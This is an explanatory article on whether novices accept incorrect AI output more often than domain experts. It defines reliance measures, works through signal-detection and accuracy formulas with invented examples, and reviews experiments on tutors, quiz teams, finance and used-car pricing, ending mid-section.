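# Do novices overrely on AI output more than domain experts?

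## The question and its terms

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting incorrect output from an AI system. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study it because AI systems now advise people on diagnoses, investments and laboratory work, and some of the advice is bad. Many expect the problem to be worse among people who know little about the subject. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) summarise the usual view that novices tend to follow even poor advice without enough scrutiny, while experts tend to discount even good advice in favour of their own judgement.

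Suppose a trainee radiologist and a specialist look at the same chest scan, which an AI tool has labelled clear. The label is wrong, because a small tumour is partly hidden behind a rib. The trainee sees nothing to contradict the tool and accepts the label, while the specialist spots the shadow and overrules it. On the next scan, the tool correctly flags a faint spot as suspicious. The trainee accepts its output again, but the specialist, who has seen hundreds of harmless spots that looked like this one, dismisses the flag and misses an early cancer. Which of them seems to use the tool better depends on which scan is considered.

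### Four outcomes

AI output is either correct or wrong, and the user either accepts it or rejects it. The two scans cover all four combinations.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is correct | Correct acceptance (trainee, second scan) | Underreliance (specialist, second scan) |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance (trainee, first scan) | Correct rejection (specialist, first scan) |

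Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting or failing to use correct AI output. Doctors are a common example of both errors. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes one who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and loses patients who could have lived.

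Both words describe what people do, which can differ from how they feel about the system. Warren and colleagues use "trust" to mean a willingness or intention to rely on something. Too much trust can cause overreliance, but so can a mistake or a wish to be able to blame the machine. People may also distrust a system but have to use it anyway. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that questionnaires about trust cannot show whether people rely on AI when they should. They judge reliance by whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

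Accepting an incorrect answer and rejecting a correct one are not equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, explains why. A health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose. The argument is a good one for her, but it depends heavily on the quality of what she falls back on. Someone with no training and nobody to ask can only guess, so rejecting a correct answer can be harmful.

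Overreliance is related to an older concept, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, traces the idea to research on aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, in which users either overlook a problem because the automated system failed to flag it or act on wrong advice from the system. Overreliance is the wider term. The trainee who accepts the "clear" label shows automation bias if the shadow was visible to her and she followed the label anyway. If she could not have recognised a tumour in any case, she has still accepted wrong output, but she had no usable evidence against it.

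Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams that answer questions with AI help, uses "over-reliance" only for cases where people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses a similar measure of automation bias, taken from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Such cases isolate the harm done by the AI, since the person was right before seeing its advice.

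The narrow count, though, complicates a comparison of novices with experts. Suppose the trainee would have called the first scan clear without the tool. Her own judgment, the tool's output and her final answer were then all wrong. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers in one tradition record this as overreliance, while those in a newer one exclude it. Novices start out wrong more often, so the narrow count discards more of their cases, and the remaining ones are probably easier. The broad meaning, any acceptance of wrong output, keeps both groups on the same set of cases, but it includes some errors the user would have made without the AI.

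### Who counts as a novice

A novice has no training or practice in the domain of the task. A domain expert has professional training and practice in that domain, regardless of their skill with AI tools. Many people fall between the two, such as a trainee radiologist, who has years of medical school but less experience than a specialist.

Researchers therefore set their own definitions of novice and expert, and these differ between studies. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on decisions in educational tutoring, the experts are experienced tutors and the novices are non-tutors recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience in the relevant techniques, but half of the participants came from biological fields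 of study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) admitted people with little or no experience with complex biological experiments, and one of the two groups came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. A biology undergraduate with no laboratory experience and a philosophy graduate can thus both count as novices, although the biology student is much more likely to notice that a chatbot has named the wrong enzyme.

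Domain expertise is also easy to confuse with three other traits, one of which is general ability. A quick reasoner with no biology experience may catch a contradiction in an AI answer that a slower reasoner misses, and may find a better answer after rejecting the AI's. Hong and colleagues measured nonverbal reasoning separately from biology experience, so they could test whether either one changes how much the AI helps.

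Skill with AI tools is distinct from domain expertise. Zhang and colleagues recruited some biology novices who had worked on evaluating language models or on prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a model answers well. These novices have no special knowledge of viruses but may know very well how a model sounds when it is making something up. A senior virologist, by contrast, may never have used a chatbot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, separates the two by measuring knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it on their own scales, apart from military background. It includes a question about which types of AI exist, with "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning" among the options.

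Self-rated expertise causes the most trouble because it is often simply called "expertise". In an experiment on personal finance decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues label participants "experts" and "non-experts" according to how much expertise the participants believed they had. They say that the labels are shorthand and don't imply credentials. They chose this measure because they read earlier research as showing that confidence in one's own competence is the main reason people resist advice. That may well be true, but a confident amateur and a practising financial adviser could resist advice equally often, and only the adviser would have good grounds for it. We can therefore learn something from perceived expertise about people's willingness to accept advice, but rather little about whether actual experts are better at spotting bad advice.

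Research on this question has included few domain experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. These experiments can show how often novices accept wrong output, but not whether professionals would have accepted less of it.

### Uplift and the model-alone score

People who worry about the misuse of AI fear that a chatbot might let novices do things that used to require specialist training, such as growing a dangerous virus. They call this gain "uplift" and define it as the difference in performance between people with AI access and comparable people without it. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to the two groups by chance.

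The group without AI usually keeps the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition in which uplift studies compare AI with "status quo tools" such as internet search. If the comparison group had neither AI nor the internet, the measured effect of AI would include help that a search engine could have given. Keeping AI out of the internet-only group takes some work now that search engines write their own answers. Hong and colleagues blocked large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), including AI summaries in search results, on the study's devices and network. Zhang and colleagues had participants search through a Google tab that omits those summaries. If people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, the two groups become more alike and the trial will tend to understate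 the AI's effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Measured uplift can also be negative, despite the word's positive sense, because people with AI sometimes do worse than people without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where AI helps someone write a better plan, from uplift that appears when the same person has to carry out the procedure at the bench.

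The model-alone score is how often the model is right on the same tasks with no human involved. Zhang and colleagues obtained one for several of their written tests by giving models the questions and requiring them to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. No such score exists for physical work, since a chatbot cannot do tasks such as moving cells from one dish to another, so Hong and colleagues could only compare their participants' laboratory results with models' scores on written biology tests.

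Those written tests, or benchmarks, are cheap to run, and AI companies commonly publish the results when they release a model. But someone estimating misuse risk wants to know how much better an untrained person would do with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* states in its glossary that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks. The result depends on what the user does with the model's answer, and the user may do much worse than the model would alone.

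Misplaced trust is one proposed reason. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. To explain why assisted novices often scored below the models they were using, Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that novices relied on the models too little. Accepting wrong answers cannot alone explain that gap, because a person who copied every answer would score the same as the model. Overreliance could still contribute if novices ask worse questions and get worse answers, or if a task has many steps and one undetected error ruins the rest.

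How evaluators account for expertise therefore affects risk estimates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that they report uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise, and cautions against extrapolating from a single benchmark or population. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run uplift trials and found that participants' uneven skill with AI was a recurring problem.

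### Two claims

People commonly expect novices to reject wrong AI output less often than domain experts do, and to accept correct AI output more often. Neither claim implies the other, and an experiment in which the AI is always right, or always wrong, can test only one of them. The overall rate at which people agree with the AI doesn't help either, because it counts acceptances of correct and wrong output together.

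Both claims could be true without novices being worse judges of AI output. A novice might accept 90 of every 100 correct outputs and 60 of every 100 wrong ones, while an expert accepts 70 and 40. The novice overrelies more and underrelies less, but both accept correct output more often than wrong output by the same margin, 30 percentage points. The novice shows more deference, a general tendency to adopt AI output whether it is right or wrong. Whether deference helps or hurts depends on how often the model is right and how well the person would have done after setting its answer aside.

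A different novice might accept 70% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Compared with the same expert, this novice still rejects wrong output less often, but accepts correct output no more often. The problem here is a complete lack of discrimination, the ability to tell correct output from wrong.

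## Measuring acceptance of correct and wrong output

Comparing how novices and experts use AI output requires three rates. The acceptance rate for correct output, h, is the share of correct outputs the user adopts. The acceptance rate for wrong output, f, is the share of wrong outputs the user adopts. Fallback accuracy, b, is how often the user is right after rejecting the output.

Suppose a trainee reads 100 scans with a tool that labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. She adopts 76 of the correct labels and 17 of the wrong ones, so h is 0.95 and f is 0.85. She judges the other seven scans herself and gets one or two right, so b is about 0.2. Her overreliance is f, and her underreliance is 1 − h. The estimate of f is less precise than the estimate of h because it rests on only 20 scans. If she had adopted two fewer wrong labels, f would have been 0.75.

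### Deference and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal, separately measures how well people distinguish a signal from noise and how readily they report one. For example, a smoke alarm with a lower threshold catches more fires but also goes off for more burnt toast. An alarm with a better sensor can catch more fires without extra false alarms.

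The same logic applies to advice. Suppose a user accepts any output that looks convincing enough, and correct outputs look somewhat more convincing on average. If she lowers her standard, she becomes more deferential and accepts more outputs of both kinds, so h and f both rise. If she learns to see which outputs are suspect, her discrimination improves and the gap between h and f widens.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to AI advice:

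d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means a person is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The threshold c is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

These formulas can give a different result from simple subtraction. In the earlier example, the novice accepted 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, while the expert accepted 70% and 40%. Both have a gap of 30 percentage points, but d′ is about 1.03 for the novice and 0.78 for the expert because the formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. When one group accepts far more output overall than the other, a small difference in discrimination may depend on the choice of measure.

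In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 online participants word puzzles that asked whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who saw AI recommendations had a lower threshold of evidence for saying a theme was present than people working alone, but they were no better at telling real themes from false ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

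Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but about the same threshold. This doesn't establish Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, because the participants were lay people and a similar average threshold doesn't show that the recommendations moved everyone's threshold by the same amount. The sensitivity measure, d′, also describes how well participants detected themes, which is a different skill from detecting AI errors.

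### Taking the first answer into account

Agreement with an AI system is poor evidence of reliance on it. In a yes-or-no task, a doctor who is right 70% of the time and never looks at the system's labels will still match about 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. These rates would make her seem to rely on the system mostly when it is right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice were the same, and compute two rates from the rest:

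- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice.

The first rate corresponds to h, and one minus the second corresponds to f, but both rates cover only cases in which the advice could have changed the outcome. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach.

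Conditioning on the first answer matters a great deal when comparing novices and experts, because novices' first answers are wrong much more often. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, while a novice alone gets 20% right and an expert 70%, whether or not the model is right. On the 80 questions the model gets right, its advice could correct 64 of the novice's answers but only 24 of the expert's. On the other 20, following the advice could lose the novice four correct answers and the expert 14. Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure in novices, since these 100 questions yield only four usable cases.

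Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the advice came without explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched from a correct answer to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. Participants mostly stuck to their first answer and seem to have had almost no idea which advice to believe. The researchers, however, take the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

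In a second group, the tool highlighted the words behind its verdict. Relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69%. The gap between the rates of switching to correct and to wrong advice grew from about 1 percentage point to 8. Participants may therefore have become slightly better at telling the two apart, although the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant. Other kinds of explanation seem to have made people defer more to the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

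Berger and colleagues provide a much larger sample, with over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. People who disagreed with the advice switched to it 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. By the formulas above, these rates indicate weak discrimination (a d′ of roughly 0.4) and a fairly strong tendency to reject advice.

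For five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues also divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. They found no systematic differences in discrimination or threshold between high and low performers. This is some evidence against the idea that weaker performers defer more, but performance within a dataset is not the same as domain expertise, because a dermatologist in the bottom third of a group of dermatologists is still a domain expert.

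A measure that leaves out all cases of initial agreement misses the harm that agreement can do. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* gave an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion rose to 64.5%. In an experiment with a single adviser, a wrong output can do similar harm by making people more certain of a wrong first answer.

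### From acceptance rates to accuracy

The acceptance rates and fallback accuracy together show how well a person will do with AI help. Let p be the model's score on its own.

If the output is correct, the user can reach the right answer in two ways. She adopts the output, with probability h, or she sets it aside, with probability 1 − h, and finds the right answer herself with probability b. If the output is wrong, only one way is left. She has to set it aside, with probability 1 − f, and then find the right answer herself. Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives her assisted accuracy, A:

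A = p[h + (1 − h)b] + (1 − p)(1 − f)b

If she would also be right with probability b when working without the AI, the formula can be rearranged to show her gain:

A − b = ph(1 − b) − (1 − p)fb

The first term covers the correct outputs a person accepts on questions they would have got wrong, and the second covers the wrong outputs they accept on questions they would have got right. Overreliance therefore does the most harm when the person would have judged well on their own.

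Berger and colleagues derive a formula of the same form from first answers. Here b is the accuracy of the first answer, h is the rate at which people switch after disagreeing with correct advice, and f is the same rate for wrong advice. Relative AI reliance can therefore be used as h, and one minus relative self-reliance as f. Agreement rates can't be used this way because they include answers that the person would have reached alone, so the formula would count that knowledge twice.

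### When fallback accuracy varies

The formula assumes that b is the same whether the model is right or wrong. This is often false, because questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply that people's first answers were right about 73% of the time when the AI was right, but about 57% when it was wrong.

The fix is to use two values of b, one for questions the model gets right and one for questions it gets wrong. Consider an expert who is right 70% of the time on her own, accepts 80% of correct outputs and accepts 35% of wrong ones, with a model that is right 80% of the time. With a single b of 0.7, her assisted accuracy is 0.843. If b is instead 0.75 when the model is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, she is still right 70% of the time alone, but her assisted accuracy falls to 0.825 because she is less accurate on the questions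 where she needs to correct the model. If she is instead more accurate on the questions the model gets wrong, the formula with a single b understates her assisted accuracy.

The assumption fails when a question has only two possible answers. Rejecting a correct answer then always leads to a wrong one, and rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the correct one, so assisted accuracy reduces to ph + (1 − p)(1 − f).

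The formula also counts each output as either accepted or rejected whole, but people don't always use advice that way. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from a grid. Some picked a treatment one step away from a plan that the AI had mentioned, and whether they did so depended on the quality of the advice. These partial changes helped to preserve the quality of their decisions. A count of acceptances would misleadingly record them as either rejections or full acceptances.

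### A worked example

In this invented example, the novice is right 20% of the time without AI and accepts nearly all of the AI's output, while the expert is right 70% of the time without AI and is much more selective.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback accuracy (b) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Acceptance of correct output (h) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance of wrong output (f) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Assisted accuracy, model right 80% of the time | 0.774 | 0.843 |
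| Assisted accuracy, model right 40% of the time | 0.402 | 0.649 |

For the novice with the better model, the sum is 0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.774.

The novice overrelies far more than the expert but also gains far more from the AI. With the better model, the novice improves by 57 percentage points and the expert by 14. With the worse model, the novice still gains 20 points, but the expert loses 5. The novice benefits from any model that is right more than about 18% of the time, while the expert needs one that is right more than about 51% of the time.

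If the novice accepted only 35% of wrong outputs, as the expert does, the novice's accuracy with the better model would rise from 0.774 to just 0.794, because the novice would replace most of the newly rejected outputs with their own wrong answers. If the expert accepted wrong outputs as often as the novice does, her accuracy would fall from 0.843 to 0.773. A high f is thus a poor guide to how much harm overreliance does, at least when all errors are equally bad. If some AI errors are dangerous and the novice's own errors are mostly harmless, rejecting wrong output matters much more than one would infer from these accuracy figures.

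The novice would do slightly better by accepting everything, with an accuracy of 0.8. Of every 100 outputs from the better model, the novice rejects seven, four of which are correct. The novice alone answers only one or two of those seven questions correctly.

Because of cases like this, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to counting every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance. They compare how often a person sides with the AI after disagreeing with it to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. A person overrelies only if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They then split the person's lost performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

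This standard is better for judging whether someone acted sensibly, but it requires a good estimate of what the ideal decision-maker would have done, which few experiments provide. Counting accepted errors is also closer to what people mean when they ask whether novices can catch an AI system's mistakes.

### More acceptance without better judgment

An experiment shows the difference between deference and discrimination in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them.

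Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, but these figures can't be compared directly because correct advice was three times as common. Correct advice made up 75% of trials, and participants accepted it on 54.2% of all trials, so h, the acceptance rate for correct advice, is 54.2 ÷ 75, or about 0.72. Wrong advice made up the other 25%, and participants accepted it on 15.3% of all trials, so f, the acceptance rate for wrong advice, is 15.3 ÷ 25, or about 0.61. Participants were therefore only slightly more likely to accept advice when it was correct.

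Mishra and colleagues also varied what participants saw. Everyone saw an overall verdict, and some also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both. The acceptance rates below follow from the published results.

| What participants saw | h | f | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
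| Plus separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Acceptance of correct advice rose by almost 10 percentage points from the plainest version to the richest, and acceptance of wrong advice rose by more than 8. Decision accuracy rose by 5 points, mainly because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. The same change in behaviour would have made decisions less accurate if the model had usually been wrong. Accuracy in every group was well below the 75% that participants could have reached by accepting all of the advice.

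Showing the separate verdicts had its effect on listings where the verdicts agreed with each other. There, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though it did not make the advice more likely to be right. The researchers had fixed the advice's accuracy at 75% for listings with and without agreement.

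Participants who scored higher on car expertise overrode wrong advice more often. This could mean that they were better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, as experts are commonly thought to be, or that they were generally more reluctant to follow advice. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing how often the same participants overrode correct advice.

### A checklist for reading studies

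Four questions help to establish what an experiment on novices and experts can show.

1. Did the errors arise naturally, or did the researchers plant them? A model's natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where people have the least to fall back on. A planted error may be easier to spot, or may sit in a case that the model would never get wrong. Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used simulated AI.

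2. How often was the AI wrong? The hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gives a firmer estimate of f, but people who keep running into errors may grow warier than they would be in ordinary use. If the AI is rarely wrong, f may rest on a handful of cases per person.

3. Did novices and experts face the same tasks and the same outputs? If experts get harder cases, they may accept more wrong output for that reason alone. When people write their own questions to a chatbot, the two groups may also receive answers of different quality, and p then differs between them along with h and f.

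4. Did the researchers record a first answer? Without one, it is hard to tell reliance from agreement that would have happened anyway. Asking for one may change behaviour, though, since people who have committed to an answer could be slower to give it up. An experiment that shows the advice from the start is closer to how many people use chatbots, even though its results are harder to interpret.

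## Why knowing less might lead people to accept more

The case for expecting novices to accept more AI output has three premises:

1. People weigh advice against their confidence in their own answer.
2. Novices are less confident in their answers than domain experts.
3. Novices have fewer independent ways to check what the AI produces.

If all three premises hold, novices should adopt more of the AI's output, right or wrong. The first two concern deference. Someone who doubts their own answer has a reason to take any advice, so h and f both go up. The third concerns discrimination, the ability to tell correct output from wrong. A gardener who knows that frost kills tomatoes can reject advice to plant them out in midwinter, while a beginner would have to look it up. A lack of checks could therefore lead novices to accept more wrong output but no more correct output.

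### Confidence and advice

People seem to take more advice when they feel less sure. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. The students divided 100% between four possible answers, saw advice from GPT-3.5, and then revised the split. Zhang measured how far they moved towards the advised answer as a share of how far they could have moved, so a student who went from 40% to 70% moved half the way. Students moved about 30% of the way on topics they were comfortable with, and about 6 percentage points further on topics that made them uncomfortable.

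Participants gave correct advice only 1.3 percentage points more weight than wrong advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was 2.9 points after Zhang adjusted for how accurate the advice had been so far. The extra weight participants gave to advice on unfamiliar topics therefore probably went to correct and wrong advice alike.

Students also gave the chatbot's advice more weight when they believed it was more accurate. When Zhang's estimate of that belief rose by 10 percentage points, the weight on the advice rose by about 6, which matched the effect of an uncomfortable topic. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar pattern when they asked 200 people in the United States to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Participants were more likely to request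 AI advice if they had less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in the AI. The first premise is therefore incomplete, because a novice who has little confidence in chatbots may reject their output as readily as an expert does.

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports on a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, made 1,440 decisions about AI suggestions. The players were confident on some questions and unsure on others, so the same people can be compared in both situations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

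| Team's attitude to its first answer | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct AI suggestion | Gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% (30 of 178) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Unsure | 1.1% (9 of 820) | 8.8% (3 of 34) |

Confident teams kept wrong answers about 15 times as often as unsure teams. Unsure teams gave up right answers more often, but this figure comes from only three cases, because unsure teams rarely had a right answer to give up. The first premise is fairly well supported here, at least for correct suggestions.

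### Feeling expert and being expert

The second premise is weaker, because people who know little about a subject don't always realise it. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people chose an answer, saw advice and could then change their answer. One group received correct advice on all eight decisions. For the last two decisions, the table compares the people in that group who rated their own financial skills highly with everyone else.

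| | Self-rated experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first answer (0 to 100) | 70 | 47 |
| First answer correct | 65% | 61% |
| Accepted the advice | 38% | 73% |
| Final answer correct | 78% | 90% |

The self-rated experts were far more confident than other people but hardly more accurate. Some of their refusals did no harm, because each question had two good options and the AI recommended the second to anyone who had already picked the first. Other refusals left mistakes uncorrected. The advice corrected little more than a third of the self-rated experts' mistakes, compared with about three-quarters of other people's. Since none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would have been better at rejecting bad advice.

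Wolczynski and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an AI system sometimes withholds advice. In a second group, the system withheld advice on two earlier decisions. Self-rated experts in this group accepted 53% of the advice on the last two decisions, compared with 38% in the group that always received advice. Everyone else accepted slightly less advice when the system had withheld some earlier, at 68% instead of 73%.

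When the researchers then replaced self-ratings with people's actual accuracy on earlier questions, accuracy did not predict how people responded to abstention. They conclude that these responses depend on how competent people believe they are, rather than on their actual competence. This is reasonable evidence about abstention, but accuracy on two to six questions is a crude measure of ability.

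Real experts may also trust themselves too much and so discount good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues report that professional forecasters in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) relied less on advice from algorithms than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Overconfidence could also be one reason some clinicians ignore correct AI output. If so, novices accept more than experts partly because experts wrongly reject good advice.

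Experts may also tire of evaluating advice. When self-rated experts who always received advice had first got a question wrong, they accepted the advice 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later, a fall that was only borderline significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own view.

### Independent checks

Some evidence suggests that people who can check AI output are harder to mislead. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, and some had an AI assistant that gave wrong answers in the third round. Those with the assistant typically accepted its wrong answers, and their accuracy dropped considerably compared with people who had no AI. The drop was much smaller among those who had engaged properly with the video, at 9.4% for short videos and 5.1%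 for long ones. They had seen the evidence, but people who choose to watch a video may also be more careful in general.

The quiz teams often used what they already knew to check the AI systems' answers. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings of the tournament and noted why teams chose their answers. When agreement between the two AI systems did not settle the answer, teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right just over 90% of the time. Teams that relied on the AI systems' stated confidence were right only a little more than half the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of subject knowledge, since teams could use it only on questions they knew something about.

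Even these players relied on superficial signs of quality. They tended to pick the AI answer whose explanation contained quotation marks, though these were only a weak sign that the answer was correct. Novices may have little besides such signs to judge an answer by.

### Tutors and non-tutors

In the tutoring experiment from *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise for a student's effort usually counts as effective, while a bare "good job" does not. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four versions with AI labels, which were right 80% of the time.

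Participants did not give a first answer before seeing the labels, but the round without AI shows how often they would have agreed with the labels without seeing them. The table compares that round with the simplest AI version, which showed only the label.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong labels, labels hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Agreed with wrong labels, labels shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
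| Agreed with correct labels, labels hidden | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| Agreed with correct labels, labels shown | 79.4% | 86.6% |

Seeing the AI's labels raised agreement with incorrect labels by 22 percentage points among non-tutors and 14 among tutors. Agreement with correct labels rose by 9 points among non-tutors and 4.5 among tutors. Non-tutors followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if knowing less leads people to accept more.

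Across all four AI versions, non-tutors agreed with 89% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, while tutors agreed with 82% and 70%. The published averages, which include the round without AI, show a similar contrast, with overreliance of 74% for non-tutors and 66% for tutors, and underreliance of 13% and 20%. The rates from the four AI versions give a d′ of about 0.4 for both groups, so the non-tutors seem to have deferred more to the AI but were no worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. They also finished with slightly higher accuracy, at about 76% compared with 72%, because the labels were usually right, though both groups would have done better by copying every label.

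The tutors, however, were no better at the task, answering correctly 70% of the time without AI, compared with 71% for the non-tutors. There was no reason to expect them to catch more of the AI's mistakes, so the difference in how much the two groups followed it probably came from something other than skill. The study's proposed explanation is scepticism or confidence in their own expertise, which would make the tutors resemble the self-rated experts in the finance experiment. Age could also explain the difference, since the tutors averaged 22 years old and the non-tutors 39.

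### Strong and weak quiz teams

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams underrelied on AI more often than they overrelied on it. They kept a wrong first answer in 3.9% of the cases where a correct suggestion was available (about 39 errors). When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases (about 11 errors).

These percentages make the teams look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. When a team started with the right answer, at least one of its two AI systems usually agreed, so the team had little reason to change its mind. Experienced players were quite willing to give way when neither system agreed with their first answer. In those cases, teams gave up a right answer 12.9% of the time (8 of 62 cases) and stuck to a wrong one only 2.0% of the time (19 of 967).

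In the same study, one strong team underrelied on the AI, one weak team overrelied on it, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only nine teams, all made up of experienced players.

### When nearly everyone is a novice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. The researchers chose an AI model that almost always answered these questions incorrectly. Participants could consult it on each question or, in one experiment, saw its answer automatically. They could always say that they didn't know.

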